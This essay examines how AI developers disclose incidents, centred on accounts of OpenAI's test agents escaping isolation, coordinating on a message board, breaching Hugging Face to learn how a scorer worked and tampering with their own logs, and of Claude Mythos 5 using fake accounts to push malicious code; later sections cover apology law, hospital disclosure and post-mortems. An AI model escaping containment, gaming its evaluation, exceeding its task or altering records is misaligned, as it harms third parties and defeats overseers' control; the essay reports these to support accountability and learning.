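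Even the longer post did not quote any harmful answers or give any test results, so another developer could not tell how convincing the good results had been. Neither post contained an explicit apology, although the first included the admission that "we fell short". Neither offered anything to people who had acted on the model's bad advice.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the measurements looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, but they can't easily check the first, because a release that OpenAI cancels may leave no public trace. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model was less flattering. That is a good result if accurate, but it doesn't show that a few uneasy testers could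 now stop a release.

### From the first statement to the technical report

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped from the test environment, worked together without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face made the first disclosure on 16 July, saying that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's systems. On 20 July they found evidence connecting those agents to Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

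OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role quickly. But it had little chance of keeping that role secret, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a break-in that nobody else could trace.

OpenAI (2026) titled its statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The two companies were cooperating, but the title presented the victim as a partner and left out whose models had attacked it. OpenAI was more candid in the text, where it said that its models were responsible, that it had reduced their tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that it was sharing early findings to help others defend themselves. It also encouraged other organisations to apply for access to its models for their own defence, which made part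 of the statement read like an advertisement.

On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published its own 23-page post-mortem on 29 July, with help from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its statement.

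Those bullet points included the news that the more capable of the two models involved was an internal prototype OpenAI had never meant to release, and that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services. On 29 July OpenAI added that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would carry out an outside assessment. OpenAI staff disclosed more at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own.

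| Question | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | The accounts of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| How isolated were the agents? | They ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Some agents had been getting online without permission since May |
| Who noticed the attack? | OpenAI's security team discovered the activity "internally" | OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned OpenAI's own systems |
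| Why did the agents attack? | They wanted the solutions to the test | They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| Which safeguards were missing? | OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses in its products | OpenAI had also not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests |

Some of these differences are understandable because OpenAI had known about its role for only a day when it published the first statement. The company could have avoided the most misleading parts by leaving out what it had not yet established, such as how isolated the agents had been.

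### The warnings in May, June and July

The most valuable addition in August was a record of the warnings that OpenAI had missed. The technical report from OpenAI describes three:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents getting online without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
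- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had knocked out an internal service, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

The agents were back online on 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI emphasises that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. That is relevant, but OpenAI did not need to know about those flaws to stop a test in which agents were already breaking its rules.

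According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although staff had identified one eight days earlier. The same failure of internal communication could easily happen at other developers. They would learn more if the report explained why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue, but it gives the staff's advice without the reason. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

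Most people probably read a summary instead of the full report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied it, mentions the signs from late May but leaves out the alert of 27 June. However, OpenAI wrote in the blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". The blog post's wording is franker because it admits a fault, and the difference may be relevant to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack.

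Both documents use the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which is too generous to OpenAI about 27 June, because staff saw the message board at the time and decided to let the test continue. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to take its testers' doubts more seriously before releasing a model. The June decision did not break that promise, since it concerned an internal test, but in both cases people at OpenAI had noticed a problem and the work went ahead.

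OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is a good reason to run such monitors, but it probably overstates how well they would have done in July. OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, so they should do well when tested on that incident.

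### What METR found and what it could not examine

In late July METR had called for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to examine the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but not how their behaviour had arisen in training.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

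The investigators' most useful finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers and would fail them for cheating, so they then spent nearly all their effort trying to fool it. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

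This changes what other developers should do. The agents already had the answers. If they had attacked to steal them, as OpenAI first said, hiding the answers better might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's August post partly agrees with METR in describing the agents' worries about the scorer, but still lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

The investigators also found that agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The agents succeeded in about 7% of the records, though only in small and obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but investigators of a future incident may have to rely on records that agents have altered more skilfully.

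METR disclosed the limits of its independence. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed to seven questions, and could remove any information that was not already public. METR stated that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because there was far too much material for its investigators to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warned that its analysis was often unreliable.

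METR also said it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, the company had planned a two-day visit but twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned changes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for the missed warnings and for the improvements since. Its account of the missed warnings is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure but an obvious reason to describe its improvements favourably.

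Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also left out the prompt researchers had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's post-mortem was more technical. However, the seven questions METR addressed did cover the agents' instructions.

### Did the models act on their own?

Amazon had insisted that an engineer, "not AI", caused the Kiro outage, but many people heard that AI was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the idea of a rogue model to OpenAI, although the word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July. The Decoder wrote that the agents had broken in "on their own". OpenAI came closer to saying this in August, when it warned that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

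The explanation is partly right. OpenAI asked its agents to hack the targets in the test, not to attack another company. Some recognised the difference. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on, while another called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. If OpenAI had blamed only a faulty setting, other developers would not have learned that agents can notice a limit and ignore it, or that they can persuade one another to do so.

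But "no human directed" this is true of almost every harmful output. Nobody directed the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a double dose. The phrase tells us that the company did not intend the harm, while blame depends mostly on whether someone could have prevented it. OpenAI's own August post shows how much the company controlled:

- Its training had sometimes rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the hacking test.
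- The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
- OpenAI allowed some agents an extremely large amount of reasoning, and those agents drove most of the incident.
- It ran the test without the system prompt, surrounding software and automatic checks that it uses in its products.

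OpenAI later measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during this test. Adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could make such attempts more than 100 times less frequent, so the agents' behaviour depended heavily on a configuration that people had chosen.

OpenAI made that choice because testers have to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to hack if they want to find out how dangerous it could be. This justifies removing the refusals, but not the lack of monitoring. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't have to make the agent any worse at hacking its assigned target. In its July statement, OpenAI did not distinguish between the two and gave a single reason for the missing safeguards. In August, it addressed monitoring separately, saying that it had not run its reasoning monitors on these tests and promising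 to do so in future.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, recommends separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This is a good rule for readers of such statements, because an incident sounds like a surprise if the company describes only what the models did, and like ordinary carelessness if it describes only what the system permitted.

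It is hard to predict whether talk of rogue models protects a company's reputation. In Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments, people stopped being lenient towards algorithms when the algorithm seemed more human. Agents that form a "swarm", give themselves names and argue about ethics seem very human, so people might blame them as they would a group of employees, and think no better of the company that deployed them.

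### Anthropic and the UK test

OpenAI built the models, designed the test environment and chose the safeguards. In another incident that July, two organisations shared these roles, so each could have blamed the other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

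AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed suspicious activity. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". In a later post, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

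Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the model's own conduct, even though AISI had already accepted part of the responsibility. It mentioned the internet access and the missing safeguards, which readers needed to know about. But it also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and it called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

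AISI's own investigation casts doubt on one excuse a developer might give for such behaviour, that the model thought everything was a simulation. Mythos 5 often did reason this way. But when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem is not unique to Anthropic.

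Anthropic and AISI published their findings on the same day, 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better in the test. The models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the improvement might not last outside tests. A reader of only one report might not have known that the question was open. AISI was not a neutral judge, because it had its own part in the incident to explain, but it had run the test itself and did not depend on Anthropic for the records.

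Outside scrutiny had already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed that summer. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 records but left some out. Staff noticed the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

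Anthropic attributed all four incidents to a misconfiguration. It had told the models they had no internet access when they did, and the models were running without the usual safeguards. Given these details, the models' mistake is easier to understand than an attack by agents that knew they were acting outside their task would be. Anthropic also admitted that its first search had been incomplete, which gave other companies a reason to repeat their own searches.

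### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would require reasoning monitors in all training and tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These promises are much more specific than "we have strengthened our safeguards", but only people with access to OpenAI's systems can tell whether the company keeps them. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

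Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

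The researchers gave more detailed accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that Wang had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

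These accounts can't settle who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss its evidence against former staff, and dismissed employees naturally describe their own conduct favourably. The accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing them "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, an employee could have broken a rule that did not exist when the investigation began.

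OpenAI needs to protect some information. METR's investigators saw unreleased research, and a company that could not keep such material confidential might stop inviting outsiders. But METR also depended on OpenAI's staff. It could not search the company's systems itself, so it had to request data. It also spoke in depth with nine researchers, whom it praised for being forthcoming. If employees believe, even mistakenly, that OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to METR in the wrong way, they may say less to the next investigator.

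The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what outside evaluators can see. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside evaluators. OpenAI could do that without discussing any individual, and evaluators would then know in advance what its staff may tell them.

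## Does the threat of lawsuits keep developers from being candid?

Employees who talk to outside investigators may fear for their jobs. Their employer also has reason to be cautious, because anyone who sues the company can use its admissions against it in court. Yet people in one experiment were more willing to settle after a full admission of fault, and a group of hospitals faced fewer lawsuits after it began disclosing its errors. These results don't transfer easily to a company with millions of users.

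### Why lawyers advise against admitting fault

US courts normally exclude statements made outside court, but they make an exception for what a party to the case has said. Robbennolt (2003) explains in *Apologies and Legal Settlement* that this usually lets an injured person present an apology as evidence, unless the other side made it during settlement talks or mediation. Lawyers and insurers therefore tend to discourage apologies. In one case Robbennolt cites, a man and his company wanted to apologise to a mother whose son was dying after an accident, but said their insurer had forbidden it. The mother's lawyer believed that an apology at that point would have prevented the lawsuit.

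Many US states have tried to solve this problem with apology laws, which stop people from using certain apologies as evidence. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986. Most of the early laws protect sympathy but not admissions of fault. Under California's law, if a driver says "I'm sorry you were hurt, the accident was all my fault", the injured person can use the second half of the sentence in court but not the first. In 2003 Colorado passed a law that protects admissions of fault as well as sympathy, but only when they come from health-care providers. California's law covers only what someone tells an injured person or that person's family after an accident, so it would give little protection to a developer that explains its mistakes in a public blog post.

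It is therefore safest for a company to express sympathy without admitting fault. OpenAI did this in the Raine case, offering its sympathies in public and blaming misuse in court.

It is less clear how much an apology harms a defendant. In 2003 Robbennolt knew of no study that had tested whether apologising makes a court more likely to find someone liable. Brian Bornstein and colleagues had tested the effect on damages, using mock jurors and an imaginary malpractice case. In one of their two experiments, jurors awarded more compensation if the physician had shown remorse both just after the error and at the trial. The other experiment had weak and mixed results. So there is only limited evidence for the lawyers' fear.

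### What an apology did to a settlement offer

Most disputes never reach a jury, so Robbennolt tested whether an apology affects settlement. 145 university employees imagined that a speeding cyclist had hit them, broken their arm, and offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. The injuries and the offer were the same for everyone, but the cyclist's words varied.

| What the cyclist said | Participants inclined to accept the offer |
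|---|---|
| No apology | 52% |
| Partial apology: sorry that you were hurt, and hoping you feel better | 35% |
| Full apology: sorry that you were hurt, and the accident was all my fault | 73% |

A partial apology, which expressed only sympathy, did no better than no apology and may have done worse. But the experiment had seven versions, so each percentage is based on only about 20 people, and the gap between no apology and a partial one amounts to three or four people. The advantage of a full apology over a partial one is larger, and Robbennolt later found more support for it in research with over 550 people. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, apologies in that research generally reduced how much money people demanded, and accepting fault worked better than expressing sympathy.

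Some participants in the first experiment also learned whether the law would let them use the apology in court. Critics such as the lawyer Lee Taft had argued that a legally protected apology loses its moral meaning because the person apologising risks nothing. But *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic*, a reply to Robbennolt, acknowledges the finding that admitting fault helped settlement whether or not the law protected the apology.

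People who have actually sued give similar answers. Robbennolt cites a survey of patients and relatives taking legal action against doctors, in which 37% said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology. They may be wrong about what would have stopped them, but notably they mentioned an explanation as well as an apology.

These findings are good for defendants, but not necessarily for the people they injured. Participants who heard a full apology were more willing to accept the same amount of money. If the parents in the pharmacy case settled for the child's hospital bill because the pharmacy had apologized fully, the pharmacy would save money and the family might receive less than a court would have awarded.

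### Hospitals that disclosed their errors

From 2001, the University of Michigan Health System did much more than apologize. It looked for medical errors itself, told patients about them in full and offered compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

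| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by about 36%, lawsuits by about 65%, and spending on legal defence by 61%. At the very least, telling patients about errors did not cause the large increase in lawsuits that a cautious lawyer might have predicted.

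A before-and-after comparison can't prove that disclosure caused the improvement, because malpractice claims were also falling across the state in the later part of the period, and the hospitals may have become safer. Kachalia told DBusiness that the decrease could have several causes. A comparison with other institutions is more informative. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, notes that the Michigan hospitals resolved claims faster than 20 physician insurers and that their costs fell relative to those insurers'. It also mentions a similar programme that had succeeded at a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. But the statistician Russell Localio told American Medical News (2010) that showing such programmes work elsewhere would take more sites and more evidence.

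Michigan's hospitals also employed their own doctors and insured themselves, so one organisation could decide to disclose an error and pay for it. A large AI developer could do the same for its own products. An online pharmacy that uses another company's model would find it harder, because the pharmacy, the developer and their insurers might all disagree about who should pay.

### Laws that protect apologies

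If fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle, apology laws should help. By 2019, 39 states and the District of Columbia had passed them for medicine. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested whether these laws reduced malpractice risk, using a national insurer's records that covered 90% of the physicians in one specialty over eight years.

Apology laws did not reduce malpractice risk. In states with these laws, physicians who did not regularly perform surgery were more likely to be sued, and their average settlement was higher. The laws made little difference for surgeons. A later paper, *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020), found that apology laws raised physicians' malpractice insurance premiums by between 10% and 16%, or about $5,000 a year for a surgeon.

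In an earlier version of the 2019 study, Viscusi, McMichael and Van Horn (2016) suggested that patients may learn something new from an apology. A patient who is recovering slowly may blame bad luck until the doctor apologises. The patient can't use the apology in court, but can hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. This explanation fits the difference between the two groups if surgical errors are usually more obvious to patients than other medical errors.

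These results seem to contradict Michigan's, but the two policies are very different. An apology law doesn't require physicians or hospitals to investigate an error, explain it or offer compensation. Most of these laws also protect only sympathy, the kind of apology that did worst in Robbennolt's experiment. A physician who relies on such a law may say just enough to make a patient suspicious and then offer nothing. The study also measured the effect of the laws, not of apologies, so it can't show whether the laws led physicians to apologise more often.

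This suggests that legal protection for apologies would not be enough to make candour worthwhile for AI companies. Michigan's results are more promising, but they came from a programme in which the hospitals also paid compensation.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Some companies have done the opposite and denied responsibility in court. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund but later admitted, according to Business Law Today, that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

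When Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, however, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, singles out that paragraph as one of the two key passages. The tribunal was interpreting Air Canada's position, since the airline had not explained why it thought it was not liable.

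The tribunal held that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline's earlier admission probably made little difference, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Denying responsibility probably did more harm, because it turned a small fare dispute into a case that lawyers around the world were discussing within days.

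The decision has limited legal weight. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. It also concerned a simple wrong answer to an ordinary customer, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when someone uses a jailbreak. But it is a warning to any deployer that hopes to blame the chatbot.

### Why a frank post-mortem can help a plaintiff

To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A company is liable only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, so what it knew beforehand is very important evidence.

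Suppose the pharmacy says only that a parent typed a weight in pounds. The family's lawyers still have to prove that the pharmacy should have expected this mistake. If the pharmacy discloses in a post-mortem that a staff pharmacist warned about this mistake in March, it gives the lawyers much of that proof. Yet other pharmacies most need to hear about that warning, because they may have ignored similar ones.

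US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so a company takes less legal risk in describing its new safeguards than in describing the warnings it missed. This may partly explain why so many companies list improvements in their statements but say little about what staff knew, although companies also have reputations to protect. We can't tell how often legal advice is the reason, since companies rarely publish it.

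Plaintiffs and regulators can demand internal documents, so a warning that a developer leaves out of a post-mortem can still end up in court. Leaving it out protects the developer mainly by keeping people from learning that they have grounds to sue.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, but foreseeability is central to them. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had described warnings of this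 kind in its August report.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) describes two more OpenAI disclosures that Bonta used against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company lawyer could reasonably cite this lawsuit as a reason to publish less.

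But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta writes that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts". Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but without the details, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had a good reason to leave them out.

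OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. It also says that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

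Bonta had been much friendlier a year earlier. In September 2025, after the Raine family sued, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman and by the steps OpenAI had taken, Bloomberg Law reported. The later case involved a different and perhaps more serious kind of failure, so cooperation alone may not explain the change. Still, a regulator who believes a company is hiding incidents has less reason to settle matters by talking.

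### When the statement itself breaks the law

Besides a negligence claim for acting carelessly, a company can face a deception claim for misleading people. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. If the court agrees, OpenAI could be liable for those assurances as well as for the weak safeguards.

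California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the penalty depends largely on how the court counts violations. A thousand violations would cost a defendant $2.5 million, and a million would cost $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

According to PPC Land, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, accusing them of both negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts while "falsely assuring users it was safe". If Florida can prove this, OpenAI's reassurances would leave it in a worse legal position than if it had said nothing.

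The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover marketing materials, security incidents and safeguards. The agency can use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation doesn't mean that either company has broken the law.

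A statement after an incident can create the same risk. Suppose the pharmacy calls the overdose "an isolated error" when its chat logs contain 20 more wrong doses. A second parent reads the statement, trusts the chatbot and gives a child too much medicine. The pharmacy has now misled a parent, whereas the first overdose might have involved only carelessness.

The risk of deception claims gives companies a strong legal reason not to lie, but a weaker reason to be informative. "We take safety very seriously" is almost impossible to prove false, whereas "a pharmacist checks every dose" is easy to disprove if it isn't true. A company worried about lawsuits can avoid deception claims by making vague statements from which readers learn nothing.

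### From one hospital to millions of users

A hospital that makes an error usually knows which patient it harmed. A doctor can explain the error in private, and the hospital can offer compensation that suits the injury. Each error is also largely separate, so admitting one provides little evidence about the next patient's case.

An AI developer often doesn't know who has been hurt. If it explains a fault publicly, users and their lawyers can all read the explanation. Because everyone uses the same model, a single admission about its training could become evidence in hundreds of cases. OpenAI already faces dozens of lawsuits over ChatGPT in one California court.

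Candour could reduce anger and still increase the number of lawsuits. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has given 1,000 families a wrong dose, but only 10 have realised it. If the pharmacy says nothing and six of the 10 sue, it faces six lawsuits. If it tells all 1,000 families, apologises and offers compensation, perhaps only 2% sue, but that is 20 lawsuits. Disclosure has made families who know about the error far less likely to sue, yet the pharmacy is worse off. The 990 families who had not realised are better off, because they can now see a doctor and claim compensation.

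Michigan's hospitals must have faced some of this risk too, since they told patients about errors they might not have noticed, and claims still fell. But a patient who has met the doctor may give more weight to an apology than a stranger who gets one by email. Uber's emailed apologies, for example, had little effect without a coupon.

The most transferable part of the Michigan programme is probably contacting injured people directly and offering compensation. A developer that keeps users' conversations could search them for a known fault and write to those affected. Letters would reach people who never read company blogs and keep the details of their cases private. A developer can't infer from the hospital results whether such letters would lead to fewer lawsuits or more.

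## Which disclosure practices lead to learning and accountability?

A private letter can help the person harmed by a fault, but other developers never see it. Other practices aim to spread the lessons more widely. Software engineers write post-mortems, aviation has independent investigators, and some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents.

Researchers have measured the results of very few of these practices. The hospital disclosure programme is an exception, because they could compare lawsuits before and after it began. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but nobody can fully separate the effect of investigations from that of other changes. The case for using the other practices in AI rests on experience in software, a few incidents and the analogy with aviation.

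### Blameless post-mortems

After a serious outage, software companies often have their engineers write a post-mortem. In a "blameless" one, the writers assume that their colleagues acted reasonably given what they knew at the time. They record what each person saw and did, then ask why the system let an ordinary mistake do so much damage. The main reason for avoiding blame is that engineers who expect punishment will leave out embarrassing details that others need.

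If the online pharmacy wrote a blameless post-mortem about the child's overdose, the pharmacy would ask why telling the chatbot to ask no questions had seemed sensible, why one person could publish that instruction, and which test would have caught the wrong dose. It would not blame the employee who gave the instruction.

The US government now recommends something similar for AI. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. They should also find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting. This advice could have helped OpenAI in July, when it resumed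 its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service.

The evidence for blameless post-mortems is mostly the experience of engineers who have tried them. Most post-mortems also stay inside the company, as Amazon's did after the Kiro outage, so other companies can't learn from them.

A blameless account can also leave nobody accountable. "A gap in our review process" sounds as if no one decided how the review should work. This benefits managers most, because they usually make that decision. If the pharmacy's managers ignored a staff pharmacist's warning, a post-mortem that treats everyone's actions as reasonable would hide the most important fact.

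A company can avoid this by protecting people who make honest mistakes and report them, but not people who knowingly accept a serious risk to others. It can withhold the engineer's name and still say which executive must fix the review process. xAI came close to doing the opposite in February 2025. Its co-founder publicly named the former employer of the employee who had changed Grok's prompt, but reportedly did not promise to improve the review process.

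### Investigators and confidential reports in aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, is independent of the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its specialists publish detailed findings and recommend changes. People who sue over a crash can't use the board's report as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. The board can therefore be frank about causes without deciding the lawsuit, and victims can still sue.

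A separate system collects reports of mistakes that did not end in a crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send these reports in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA cannot punish the people who report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days, unless they involve a crime or an accident.

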